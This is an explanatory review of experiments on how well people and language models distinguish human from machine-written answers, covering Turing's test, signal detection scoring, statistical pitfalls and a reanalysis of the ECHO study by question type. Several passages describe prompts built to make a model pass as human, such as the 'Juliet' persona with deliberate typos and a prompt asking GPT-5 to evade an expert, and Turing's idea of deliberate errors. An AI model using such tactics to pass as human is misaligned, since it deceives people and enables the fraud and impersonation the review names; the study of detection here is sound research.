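# How well people and language models tell human answers from machine answers, and how accuracy varies with the question

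## What a detection experiment asks

Detection experiments measure how well a judge can tell a person's writing from a language model's. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the usual experiment, the judge reads answers to a question and says which came from a person and which from the machine. The judge can be a person or another language model. The form of the experiment affects the results a good deal.

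In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a short story about people, of the sort psychologists use to test whether someone can work out what another person is thinking. The judge then saw a question about one of the characters and two answers, one from a person and one from an OpenAI GPT model, and had to pick the person's. In an invented example, Maya burns the dinner, her guest asks for a second helping, and the question is why he asked. One answer is "he didnt want her to feel bad about the food". The other is "He asked for more because he wanted to spare Maya's feelings. Although the meal was burnt, taking a second helping showed that he valued her effort." Both answers are correct. The researchers also kept only answers that showed an understanding of the story, so judges could not tell the two apart by looking for a misunderstanding.

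Guessing gets about 50% of such trials right, so a judge who scores 75% is using some information in the text. For example, a judge who recognises the human answer in half of the trials and guesses in the other half would average 75%, which is 50% plus half of the remaining 50%.

A score of 30% over ten trials means little, because a judge flipping a coin would get three or fewer right about one time in six. Over a hundred trials, coin flips would score that low only about once in 25,000 attempts, so a judge who scores 30% has almost certainly noticed a real difference between the answers and attached the wrong labels to it. Reversing every verdict would raise the score to 70%. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when Zhao and colleagues asked it to pick the human answer. It was wrong more often than right, because it tended to take the longer answer for the human one and the longer answers came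 mostly from GPT-4.

Several groups have a practical stake in these scores. A survey researcher who pays strangers to fill in questionnaires needs the answers to come from people. An examiner marks an essay as evidence of what the student can do. A patient may want to know whether a clinician wrote the reply to their message. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) lists risks for people who meet strangers online: fraud, the impersonation of particular people, and astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots campaign.

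### Judges, trials and scores

The Maya example is a paired trial, in which the judge sees one human and one machine answer to the same question and must say which is which. In a single-answer trial, the judge sees one text and labels it human or machine. Detection accuracy is the share of trials in which the judge is right. Researchers who care more about the machine's performance than the judge's often report the deception rate, the share of paired trials in which the judge takes the machine's answer for the human one. In paired trials the two figures add up to 100%, so a deception rate of 40% is a detection accuracy of 60%.

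*How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (Ng, Tse and colleagues, 2024) confuses the deception rate with the detection rate. In its experiment, models imitated ordinary people, and those people's acquaintances tried to pick out the real answers. The paper defines its "success rate" as how often the judge chose the model's answer over the real person's, which is a deception rate. But it then explains a rate of 90% as a sign that the model imitates people badly, when by its definition the acquaintances mistook the model for their friend nine times in ten.

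The chance level is the accuracy that pure guessing would give. In paired trials it is 50%. In single-answer trials, tossing a coin also gives 50%, but the accuracy of a judge who always gives the same label depends on the mix of texts. Rathi and colleagues had 111 students take part in 616 short text conversations, 395 of them with a machine. Calling every partner a machine would have been right 64% of the time, which was also the students' actual accuracy. Yet the students could tell the two apart to some degree, since they recognised 71% of the humans and 60% of the machines. Because overall accuracy alone doesn't show this, researchers separate a judge's sensitivity (how well the judge tells the sources apart) from response bias (a habit of favouring one label or position).

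Rathi and colleagues ran a live test, in which the judge chats with the unknown party and chooses the questions. In a fixed-answer test, the judge reads material that the researchers collected beforehand and cannot ask anything. Live judges can follow up on a suspicious reply, but this may help them only a little. In the study, live judges were right 64% of the time and other students from the same pool who read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

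Ng and colleagues chose fixed answers because a live judge can ask for something like the current time, which a model without a clock can't give, and the experiment then tests only whether the model has a clock. Fixed answers also let the researcher decide which questions every judge sees. In a live test, the judges who ask about feelings may be different people, with different suspicions, from those who set logic puzzles, so it's hard to tell whether the question or the judge affected accuracy.

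### From the imitation game to GPT-3

The live test is the older of the two designs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one based on a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out from their replies which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

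That standard differs from the 50% that people now tend to associate with the test, because it compares the machine with a human impostor rather than with chance. Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, which means a deception rate of at least 30%. Two cognitive scientists claimed in 2026 that language models had passed the Turing test, after live tests with two hidden parties. Because these standards differ, such a claim means little without a stated standard.

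Turing's sample questions already covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and the mistake fits an argument Turing makes later in the paper. Critics had said that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting arithmetic problems, because it would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

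In 1996 the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed a version of the Turing test in which a machine is the interrogator. His article *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* argues that the Turing test relies so heavily on the judge's everyday ability to see minds in other things that it could also be used to look for that ability in a machine. *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998) gives the passing condition. The machine should be unable to tell two humans apart, or to tell a human from a machine of its own class, but it should succeed wherever a human judge would. Because it has to match human discrimination, including the failures, a machine with perfect accuracy would not pass.

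Watt addressed several objections, including that a machine could fake the result. He conceded that a machine could easily fake an inability to tell humans from machines, but not a human level of ability. Another objection was that a machine judging a copy of itself might use what it knows about itself to recognise the copy, much as one identical twin could identify the other by asking about eye colour. He thought the experimenter should choose participants to rule this out. Researchers now often have a model judge text from the same model, however, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4 and GPT-5. They have also mostly dropped Watt's passing condition and just measure the machine judge's accuracy.

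For decades machines were too weak to make the judge's task hard, but that had changed by 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3 that year, included a detection experiment with news articles. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had language models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words to go with them. Around 80 people in the United States judged each model's output. These were single-answer trials, in which a participant saw either the real article or the machine's for each headline and chose from five options, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers left the "I don't know" responses out of the score.

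Participants were right 86% of the time against a deliberately bad model and 76% of the time against the smallest ordinary model. Accuracy then fell unevenly to 52% for the largest version of GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%), where chance was 50%. A second experiment with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. The result was striking at the time but is now dated, because GPT-3 is many model generations old and its readers in 2020 had little experience of machine prose.

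### Why the kind of question might matter

That 52% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between articles. The hardest GPT-3 article to identify, about a split in the United Methodist Church, got an accuracy of 12%, so nearly everyone who offered a verdict thought a human wrote it. The easiest, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo, got only 61%, although it repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Each figure comes from about 80 readers at most, so the figures are somewhat noisy, but not noisy enough for a true accuracy of 50% to show up as 12%.

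Individual texts clearly differ, then, but that doesn't show that kinds of question differ in some regular way. There are decent reasons to expect that they do, though these reasons don't all lead to the same prediction.

Some questions allow more varied answers than others. Asked for the capital of Australia, a person and a model will both say Canberra, so the judge can't tell them apart. Asked what makes a good friend, they can choose from thousands of reasonable replies, so every choice of example or word is a possible clue. But a question with few acceptable answers can also help the judge if either the person or the machine tends to get it wrong. Turing's critics made this point about arithmetic.

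Questions also differ in how long and how personal a natural answer is. Longer answers should give a judge more clues. The GPT-3 paper cites earlier research in which people did better with longer passages, though its own longer articles were no easier to detect than the short ones. To answer a question about someone's last job or worst holiday, a model has to invent details, which is a weakness only if the judge can check them. The acquaintances whom Ng and colleagues recruited might know that their friend never went to Portugal, but a stranger would not.

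A model's habits can also give it away. In the stories experiment, GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. With GPT-5, the difference in length had largely gone, and punctuation and typos were more revealing. These habits will show more on some questions than on others. The Canberra question might turn out to be easy after all, if the person types one word and the model adds two sentences about Sydney and Melbourne. Because habits change between models, a kind of question that exposes one model may not help detect its successor.

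The hypothesis is therefore that detection accuracy varies with the kind of question, and that the pattern depends on the model and on the judge. Some early evidence against it is weaker than it sounds. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that people identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, and found no sign that accuracy on any one kind of text differed from the overall figure for GPT-3. But judges who are guessing on everything will be equally accurate on every kind of text. With GPT-2, which people could detect to some extent, accuracy on stories was 62%, a few points above the average. It also fell the most with GPT-3, to 48%.

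A fair test needs the same judges and the same model across several kinds of question, with enough trials of each kind to rule out luck as the cause of any differences. Ng and colleagues attempted something close to this with ten kinds. They chose these partly from a social media survey about which questions would tell a person from a language model. The respondents evidently thought the choice of question matters, but their opinion is not evidence that judges do better on the questions they picked.

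## How the experiments are built and scored

Researchers comparing kinds of question have to make several choices before any judge reads an answer. Some of these choices can change accuracy by ten points or more, and differences in them make published results hard to compare. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the researchers could only guess why earlier findings conflict, because the experiments differed in so many ways, including genre, language and model.

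### Questions and human answers

The choice of questions can raise or lower accuracy. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten questions that patients had sent to one clinician and paired each with either the clinician's reply or one from ChatGPT. The 392 American judges were right 49.0% of the time on the hardest question and 85.7% on the easiest. The topic, model and judges were the same throughout, so an experiment with only one or two questions of a given kind may, by chance, make that kind look easy or hopeless to judge.

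Accuracy depends partly on who wrote the human answers and how hard they tried. Asked what makes a good friend, a low-paid survey taker might type "someone who listens i guess", which a chatbot is unlikely to write unless told to. An edited paragraph by a professional is much closer to a chatbot's style. So accuracy tends to be higher when the human answers are careless than when they are polished.

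Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, needed human answers to about 37,000 questions and couldn't afford to commission them, so they used existing ones from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and collections of medical dialogues. On one set of short factual questions, the human answers averaged 35 words and ChatGPT's 132. On a set built from Wikipedia entries about computing, the human answers were slightly longer, averaging 229 words to ChatGPT's 208. A judge who always picked the longer text as the machine's would do very well on the first set and poorly on the second. That difference in accuracy comes from where the researchers found the human answers, though it could be mistaken for an effect of the kind of question.

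Participants may also use a chatbot to write their answers. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot available on the same screen. Their submissions matched the chatbot's messages almost word for word, with an average overlap of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a straight copy. The average was still 0.95 among the writers he had warned that a detection tool would check their text. Tabach supplied the chatbot, so his figures don't show how often people do this in secret. When they do, accuracy moves towards chance. If a model wrote a fifth of the "human" answers in a paired test, judges who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 70% of the time, because they would be guessing on those trials.

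### Machine answers and cleaning

The simplest way to get a machine answer is to send the model only the question. The model then replies at its default length and in its default style, which usually gives the judge the most clues. To remove length as a clue, Nov and colleagues asked ChatGPT for roughly as many words as the clinician had written. Guo and colleagues added "Explain like I'm five" to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for such explanations.

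A persona prompt goes further. A model told to answer as a bored nineteen-year-old who types in lower case may write a reply about friendship that looks a lot like the survey-taker's. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had GPT-5 write game theory exam problems. One of their prompts warned the model that an expert would try to tell its problems from those of human instructors and asked it to evade detection. Any of these instructions lowers accuracy if it works.

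A researcher can also generate many answers and keep the ones that look most human. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman did this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), using the kind of self-description people post on dating or job sites. They trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) on earlier judges' verdicts, then used them to select generated profiles that people would probably take for human. New judges called those profiles human 65.7% of the time, but called real people's profiles human only 51.7% of the time. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of 43%, which is below chance. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the method would work with newer ones. Low accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report their prompt and how many answers they discarded.

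Cleaning the answers usually lowers accuracy too, because it removes clues to who or what wrote them. Nov and colleagues corrected the clinician's typos and deleted ChatGPT's suggestions to consult a healthcare provider. Golub and colleagues had a model rewrite every text in one style. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, which removed about a quarter of the human answers but only one of GPT-4's 120.

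Cleaning also changes what the experiment measures. If a researcher corrects "i'd say loyalty tbh" to "I'd say loyalty", the experiment tests whether anything besides spelling separates the two sources, rather than whether people can spot a chatbot on a forum, where the typos would remain. Accuracy on the two tests may be very different. Rewriting the human texts with a model may also make them sound like a machine wrote them, and judges in single-answer trials may then label nearly everything as machine-written.

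### Showing the answers to judges

Telling human answers from machine answers is easier with a pair, one of each, than with a single answer. A tidy writer could have produced a tidy paragraph about friendship, but next to "someone who doesn't flake" it looks much more like a chatbot's. Guo and colleagues' experienced testers did better with pairs. The order within a pair also matters because some judges favour one position. If the human answer always came first, a judge who tends to choose the first answer would score well at picking the human, even if they couldn't tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders.

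The researchers also varied the instruction. When a pair contains one human answer and one AI answer, finding either one is logically the same task, yet people did better when asked to find the AI answer. With GPT-5's answers, their scores correspond to an accuracy of about 65% for "pick the AI" and 55% for "pick the human". The gap was smaller with GPT-4's answers. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of what machine prose looks like than human prose, but that is a guess. A ten-point difference caused by the wording of the task is enough to hide a real difference between kinds of question or create a false one.

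Judges may also know in advance what share of the answers came from machines. Nov and colleagues told theirs that five replies came from the clinician and five from the chatbot. This probably raises accuracy a little, since a judge who is sure that five replies are human can label the rest by elimination.

Paying judges for correct answers had almost no effect in the only direct comparison among these studies. Jakesch and colleagues found that judges of dating profiles were right 51.6% of the time with a bonus for accuracy and 51.4% without. Golub and colleagues paid $0.50 for each correct answer, up to $20, and their judges averaged 50.9%. Judges in both studies did barely better than guessing, and trying harder doesn't help much if they don't know what to look for. Payment might do more where careful readers could find clues that hasty readers would miss.

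### Hits, false alarms and d′

In single-answer trials, the hit rate is the share of machine answers that the judge labels "machine", and the false-alarm rate is the share of human answers that the judge labels "machine". A judge who labels every answer "machine" has a hit rate of 100%, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For their single-answer trials, Guo and colleagues report only the hit rate on ChatGPT's answers.

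Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Statisticians write the reverse operation as Φ, so Φ(1) is about 84%.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. In this theory, the judge forms an impression of how machine-like each text is and says "machine" when that impression passes a threshold. Machine texts score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but does not change d′.

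Response bias has its own measure, c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The value of c is 0 for a judge who favours neither label, negative for one who leans towards "machine" and positive for one who leans towards "human". The students in Rathi and colleagues' live test recognised 60% of the machines and mistook 29% of the humans for machines. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of 0.15, a slight lean towards "human". A judge who called every partner a machine would have matched the students' accuracy but had a d′ of 0.

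Bias can also make accuracy understate ability. In *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Birmingham, Georgeson compares imaginary doctors with an imaginary program that looks for tumours on X-rays. The doctors find 80% of the tumours and wrongly report one on 20% of the healthy plates. The program finds 98% and wrongly reports 38%. Both are right on 80% of plates, but d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the program. The program's strong bias towards reporting a tumour lowers its accuracy.

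Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that d′ is free of response bias only if the judge's impressions of human and machine answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. Checking this requires graded responses, such as a scale from "certainly human" to "certainly machine", rather than plain "human" or "machine" labels.

Paired trials need a small adjustment, because every trial contains both a human and a machine answer. Zhao and colleagues treated "first" as the response. If the task is to pick the AI, a hit is saying "first" when the AI answer comes first, and a false alarm is saying "first" when it comes second. Take a judge who favours neither position and is right with probability A. The hit rate is then A and the false-alarm rate is 1 − A. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, z(1 − A) equals −z(A), so d′ = z(A) − z(1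 − A) = 2z(A). Rearranging gives the accuracy:

A = Φ(d′/2)

A d′ of 0.27 therefore means an accuracy of about 55%, since Φ(0.135) is 0.55, and a d′ of 2.0 means about 84%.

Other researchers, such as Georgeson, divide z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) by √2 in paired trials. A pair gives the judge two texts to go on, so the same ability produces a larger difference than it would with single answers. In theory the difference is larger by a factor of exactly √2, so dividing by √2 gives a d′ comparable with one from single-answer trials. Accuracy in pairs is then Φ(d′/√2), the formula Stanislaw and Todorov give for converting between the two designs. Depending on the convention, one paper could report a d′ of 2.0 and another 1.4 for judges who performed identically. The table shows both versions for Zhao and colleagues' judges.

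| Judge, source of the machine answers and instruction | d′ as reported | d′ divided by √2 | Accuracy if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-5, pick the human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 55% |
| People, GPT-5, pick the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 65% |
| People, GPT-4, pick the human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 71% |
| People, GPT-4, pick the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 75% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5, either instruction | about 2.0 | about 1.4 | 84% |

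The 84% in the last row is probably too low. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% has no finite z value, so researchers commonly add half a response to the count and one trial to the total. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgements in each order. With the correction, four hits out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and no pair can score above 2.56. GPT-5's average of 2.0 is not far below that maximum, so its actual share of correct choices may have been nearer 90%. The correction matters much less for scores close to 0.

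### When guessing doesn't give 50%

Some experiments show judges a group of answers. If the judge has to find the one human answer among m, guessing is right 1/m of the time, or 20% with five answers. An accuracy of 40% would be twice the chance level with five answers, but below chance in a paired test, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

The chance level also depends on the scoring rule and what the judge knows. Suppose a judge labels two answers separately, without knowing that one is human and the other is machine-written. Coin flips would get each label right half the time, but both right only a quarter of the time, so the chance level is 25% if a set counts as correct only when both labels are right. If the judge knows there is one of each, the chance level is 50%, because one label determines the other.

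### How many judgements are enough

With 100 judgements and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points. An observed accuracy of 58% would be compatible with both guessing and a true accuracy of 65%. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so narrowing it to ±5 points takes 400 judgements. Guo and colleagues used about 30 questions from each source with two to five testers, so each test had about 60 to 150 judgements per source.

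Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With that power and the usual 5% risk of a false positive, an experiment needs about 195 judgements to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from the 50% expected by chance, about 780 for 55%, and about 4,900 for 52%. Comparing accuracy on two kinds of question takes more judgements than comparing one with chance, because both accuracies are uncertain. If judges' true accuracy is 60% on stories and 50% on factual questions, an experiment needs about 390 judgements on each to detect the difference with the same power.

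Showing that judges are guessing requires an equivalence test. A small experiment that finds no significant difference from 50% accuracy isn't enough.

### Judgements that come in clusters

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent of the others, which isn't true in most experiments. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) found that some people are much better at the task than others. If ten people make 100 judgements each and two of them happen to be very good, the average will be higher than it would be with ten more typical people, and having 1,000 judgements doesn't correct for that. Readers often can't check for this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of 30 studies of AI-generated text and other media, found that most reported one accuracy for all judgements together and none for individual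 judges.

Judgements on the same question are also correlated, because everyone sees the same clues. Nov and colleagues had 392 people judge ten replies each, 3,920 judgements in all, and average accuracy was about 65%. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be only ±1.5 points. But accuracy on the ten questions ranged over 37 points, which suggests a standard deviation of around 12 points between questions. For claims about patients' questions in general, the sample is ten questions, so the interval is closer to ±9 points.

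Tabach's experiment has this problem too. He asked 251 judges to compare texts by warned and unwarned writers and say which text a human had written, although all the writers had used the chatbot. Judges chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons, and he calculates that guessing would produce a deviation this large about once in 4,000 experiments. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they all used the same 41 texts by 21 people, so each text appeared in nearly 100 comparisons on average. Two or three warned writers with an unusually natural style could have produced the result even if the warning had no effect.

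Zhao and colleagues took only one judgement from each person, which is why they needed more than 3,800 people. They estimated their intervals by drawing whole pairs of answers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the results 1,000 times, to allow for chance in which answers were included. Golub and colleagues, whose judges each classified 40 problems, kept the judges' responses fixed and repeatedly shuffled which problems were labelled "human". This shows how often an accuracy at least as high as the real one would occur if the labels were unrelated to the responses, and it preserves any tendency of the judges to agree about particular problems.

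### Ten kinds of question, many comparisons

Testing several kinds of question raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose judges are guessing on all ten kinds and a researcher tests each kind against 50%. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out significant is about 40%. Comparing every kind with every other takes 45 more tests, and about two of those would come out significant by chance.

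Rankings of question types are just as unreliable. If judges were really right 55% of the time on every type, and each type had 100 judgements, measured accuracy on the best and worst types would still typically differ by about 15 points. Chance alone could easily produce a finding such as "people spot AI on moral questions but not on factual ones".

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each needs a p-value below 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues used a less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Both methods require a bigger experiment. Under the plain Bonferroni correction, telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,330 independent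 judgements for each kind of question, or roughly 13,000 for all ten. A researcher who names one comparison in advance, such as moral against factual questions, can test it at the ordinary 5%.

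## An experiment with ten question types

Ng and colleagues' 2024 experiment, ECHO, measured how well language models imitate ordinary people. Earlier research on role-play had mostly asked models to imitate celebrities or fictional characters. Judging an imitation of an ordinary person requires people who know that person, so Ng and colleagues recruited acquaintances. They also sorted their questions into ten types and had the same judges answer several of them about the same person, which makes ECHO a fairly direct test of whether accuracy depends on the question.

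### How ECHO worked

Ten people filled in an online form about themselves. It covered ten subjects, including their job, hobbies, values, favourite books, way of solving problems and a memorable experience, and it asked which phrases they often use. The researchers required complete answers and could exclude careless ones. They turned each person's form into a profile and gave it to seven systems that had to imitate that person.

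Six of the systems combined one of three prompting methods with one of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo. Role-play prompting tells the model that it is the named person, supplies the profile and has the model confirm the role before the real question. With RoleGPT, the model turns the profile into a character description, writes sample questions and answers in character, and then answers the real question with those samples in its prompt. Juliet, a persona prompt from an earlier live test, tells the model to convince an interrogator that it is human by being blunt and nonchalant and making frequent typing errors.

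The seventh system used GPTs, an OpenAI feature that lets people build a custom version of ChatGPT from written instructions. The researchers told theirs to write short answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points, and that people's answers averaged about 40 to 60 words.

GPT-4 wrote five questions for each of the five general types, which need no knowledge of the person. For the five specific types, it wrote questions tailored to each participant's background. The researchers removed some of these, such as questions about gut bacteria and health, because they were too specialised for the participants or their friends to follow. Each participant then answered five general and five specific questions, and so did the systems imitating that participant.

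At least seven acquaintances of each participant judged ten pairs of answers. Every pair contained the participant's real answer and one from a randomly chosen system, and the judge tried to pick the real one. The researchers standardised capitalisation and spacing and corrected misspellings beforehand, which must have removed most of the typing errors that Juliet asks for.

### Accuracy on each type

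Ng and colleagues report a deception rate for each question type, which they call the "success rate". The accuracies below are 100% minus that rate. The example questions are invented.

| Question type | Family | What it asks for | Example | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | General | Views on existence, knowledge or ethics | Would you want to live forever? | 63.3% |
| Problem solving | General | A practical solution | Your flight is cancelled the night before a wedding. What do you do? | 61.3% |
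| Creativity | General | An original idea or imagined scenario | What would you add to a bicycle to make it useful at sea? | 61.0% |
| Ethical dilemma | General | A moral judgement in an unclear case | Would you report a friend who cheated in an exam? | 60.5% |
| Logical | General | Structured reasoning | All of Ann's cats are black and Tom is ginger. Could Tom be hers? | 58.8% |
| Interest | Specific | How a hobby shapes the person's outlook | Has climbing changed how you deal with fear? | 57.7% |
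| Emotional | Specific | How the person feels and copes | How did you feel when you left your first job? | 54.6% |
| Insightful | Specific | The person's own view of something they know | What do people misunderstand about nursing? | 53.3% |
| In-depth personal | Specific | Experiences that formed the person | Which event changed your life most? | 51.0% |
| Future prediction | Specific | Hopes, plans and forecasts | Where do you expect to be working in ten years? | 50.6% |
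| All ten | | | | 57.2% |

Acquaintances were more accurate on every general type than on any specific type, averaging 61.0% on general questions and 53.4% on specific ones. This is surprising, because knowing someone should help most with questions about that person. On questions about the person's life and future, judges did about as well as chance.

The gap also varied between systems. The next table gives the judges' accuracy against each system, averaged over the five types in each family. Its last column shows how often the machine's answer was longer than the person's.

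| System | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, specific | Machine answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompting, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.8% | 55.3% | 86% |
| RoleGPT, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.9% | 52.3% | 78% |
| Juliet, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.9% | 61.8% | 67% |
| Role-play prompting, GPT-4-Turbo | 60.5% | 45.3% | 95% |
| RoleGPT, GPT-4-Turbo | 62.7% | 53.8% | 31% |
| Juliet, GPT-4-Turbo | 56.4% | 56.8% | 5% |
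| Custom chatbot (GPTs) | 54.7% | 48.9% | 78% |

Judges were 6 to 15 points less accurate on specific questions with five of the seven systems. With Juliet there was no gap on either model. Accuracy was a little over four points lower with GPT-4-Turbo than with GPT-3.5-Turbo on both families, so the gap between the families stayed about the same.

The judges seem to have made little use of length. Against role-play prompting on GPT-4-Turbo, always picking the shorter answer as the human one would have worked 95% of the time, while the acquaintances were right about 53% of the time. Over all seven systems, the same rule would have scored 62.9%, compared with the acquaintances' 57.2%. But the rule is easy to state with hindsight, and it would have failed badly against Juliet on GPT-4-Turbo, which nearly always wrote the shorter answer.

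### How much of the pattern is luck

Ng and colleagues don't report the number of judgements behind each percentage. If seven acquaintances of each of ten people judged ten pairs each, there would be 700 judgements, or about 70 for each type.

Going by the percentages, there seem to have been more. If each percentage is a plain share of judgements, then one system's 17.4% deception rate on problem-solving questions must come from at least 23 judgements (four out of 23), because no smaller number gives that figure. The minimums for all the general question types and systems, worked out the same way, add up to 610 judgements. Each judge answered as many specific questions as general ones, so the total must be at least 1,220, or about 120 per type.

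The largest gap between two question types is 12.7 points, between philosophical questions and future predictions. That is 1.6 standard errors with 80 judgements on each type, 2.0 with 120, and about 2.2 with 150. But these are the highest and lowest of ten types, and with 120 judgements on each, chance alone would typically produce a slightly larger gap between the highest and lowest, about 14 points.

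If all ten question types were equally hard to judge, chance alone would give their accuracies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, with 120 judgements per type. The observed standard deviation is also about 4.5 points. So ECHO provides no good evidence that philosophical questions are easier to judge than logical ones, or that emotional questions differ from questions about someone's plans.

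The difference between general and specific questions holds up better. Chance would rarely put all five general types above all five specific ones, though it could easily spread ten scores over 13 points. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten types come top, and only two separate the families completely, so the odds against this by chance are 125 to 1. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of judgements. The division into general and specific was also part of the experiment's design, so it wasn't chosen to fit the results.

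Counting judgements gives a similar result, since with 610 on each family, the 7.5-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. But ten people each answered five general and five specific questions, so the figure for each family rests on about 50 human answers. If accuracy varied between ECHO's questions as much as it did between the patients' questions that Nov and colleagues used, the gap would be only about two standard errors. The gap is probably real, but a repeat with other people and other questions might find a much smaller one.

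Results for a single system on a single question type are far less reliable. The highest deception rate that Ng and colleagues found was 83.3%, for RoleGPT on GPT-4-Turbo with in-depth personal questions. That could be as few as five judgements out of six, which would give a 95% interval of 44% to 97%. The same system's rate on emotional questions was 25%, and it seems unlikely that its ability to imitate people really differs that much between the two types.

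This number also distorts the main table, because the figure for each question type is the plain average of the seven systems' rates, so a rate based on very few judgements counts as much as one based on thirty. Without the 83.3%, accuracy on in-depth personal questions rises from 51.0% to 56.7%, which moves that type from next to last to around the middle. All five specific types would still rank below all five general ones, and the average gap would be 6.4 points instead of 7.5.

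Ng and colleagues draw conclusions about the strengths and weaknesses of particular systems from some of these small samples. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with RoleGPT had a deception rate of 50.0% on logical questions, the highest of any system and exactly what a perfect imitation would score, yet they conclude that it struggles on them. Rates based on about 20 judgements would also vary between question types even if a model were equally good at everything, but they worry that GPT-4-Turbo might have become over-specialised because some of its rates are high and others low.

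### Why friends might do worse on personal questions

The most likely explanation is that the systems had read the person's profile. When GPT-4 asked a climber about climbing, it based the question on the climber's background, and the imitating model had a description of that background too. The model's answer would mention the right hobby and perhaps the right attitude, so a friend who checked the content would find nothing wrong with either the climber's answer or the model's. For a question about immortality, the model has to rely on its general writing habits, because the profile contains little or nothing on the subject.

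ECHO doesn't test this explanation directly. A direct test would give some systems the profile and others only the questions, and check whether the gap disappeared. Juliet's result doesn't fit the explanation well, because its prompt also included the profile and acquaintances were no worse on specific questions. But each system's gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so Juliet's gap of zero and role-play prompting's gap of 15 are both compatible with a true gap of 7 or 8.

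*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a model with information about someone may gain most from it on personal questions. The researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of the volunteer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Some were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the messages. Others searched the old messages for relevant ones and put them in the prompt. The researchers tested everyday prompts, such as a question about recent news, and questions of opinion, such as "When reading news, do you care more about facts or opinions?" Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where the tone and brevity of the reply matter most. Looking up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences.

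The same experiment casts doubt on another explanation of ECHO's result, that knowing someone doesn't help much in recognising their answers. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer and the five imitations by plausibility. They put the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, did not, and they significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answers. With only one volunteer and few judges, the exact figures matter less than the direction, but the friends evidently knew something useful that the profile didn't contain.

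ECHO's acquaintances may have gained so little because they knew the participants less well. Ng and colleagues asked for acquaintances, whereas the volunteer's judges were friends of several years. ECHO's imitations also came from GPT-4-Turbo, a much more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B. It's also possible that the acquaintances did use what they knew and that strangers would have scored below 50% on the specific questions, but no strangers judged ECHO's answers. Ng and colleagues accept that judges who had only read about the participants would have been a useful addition.

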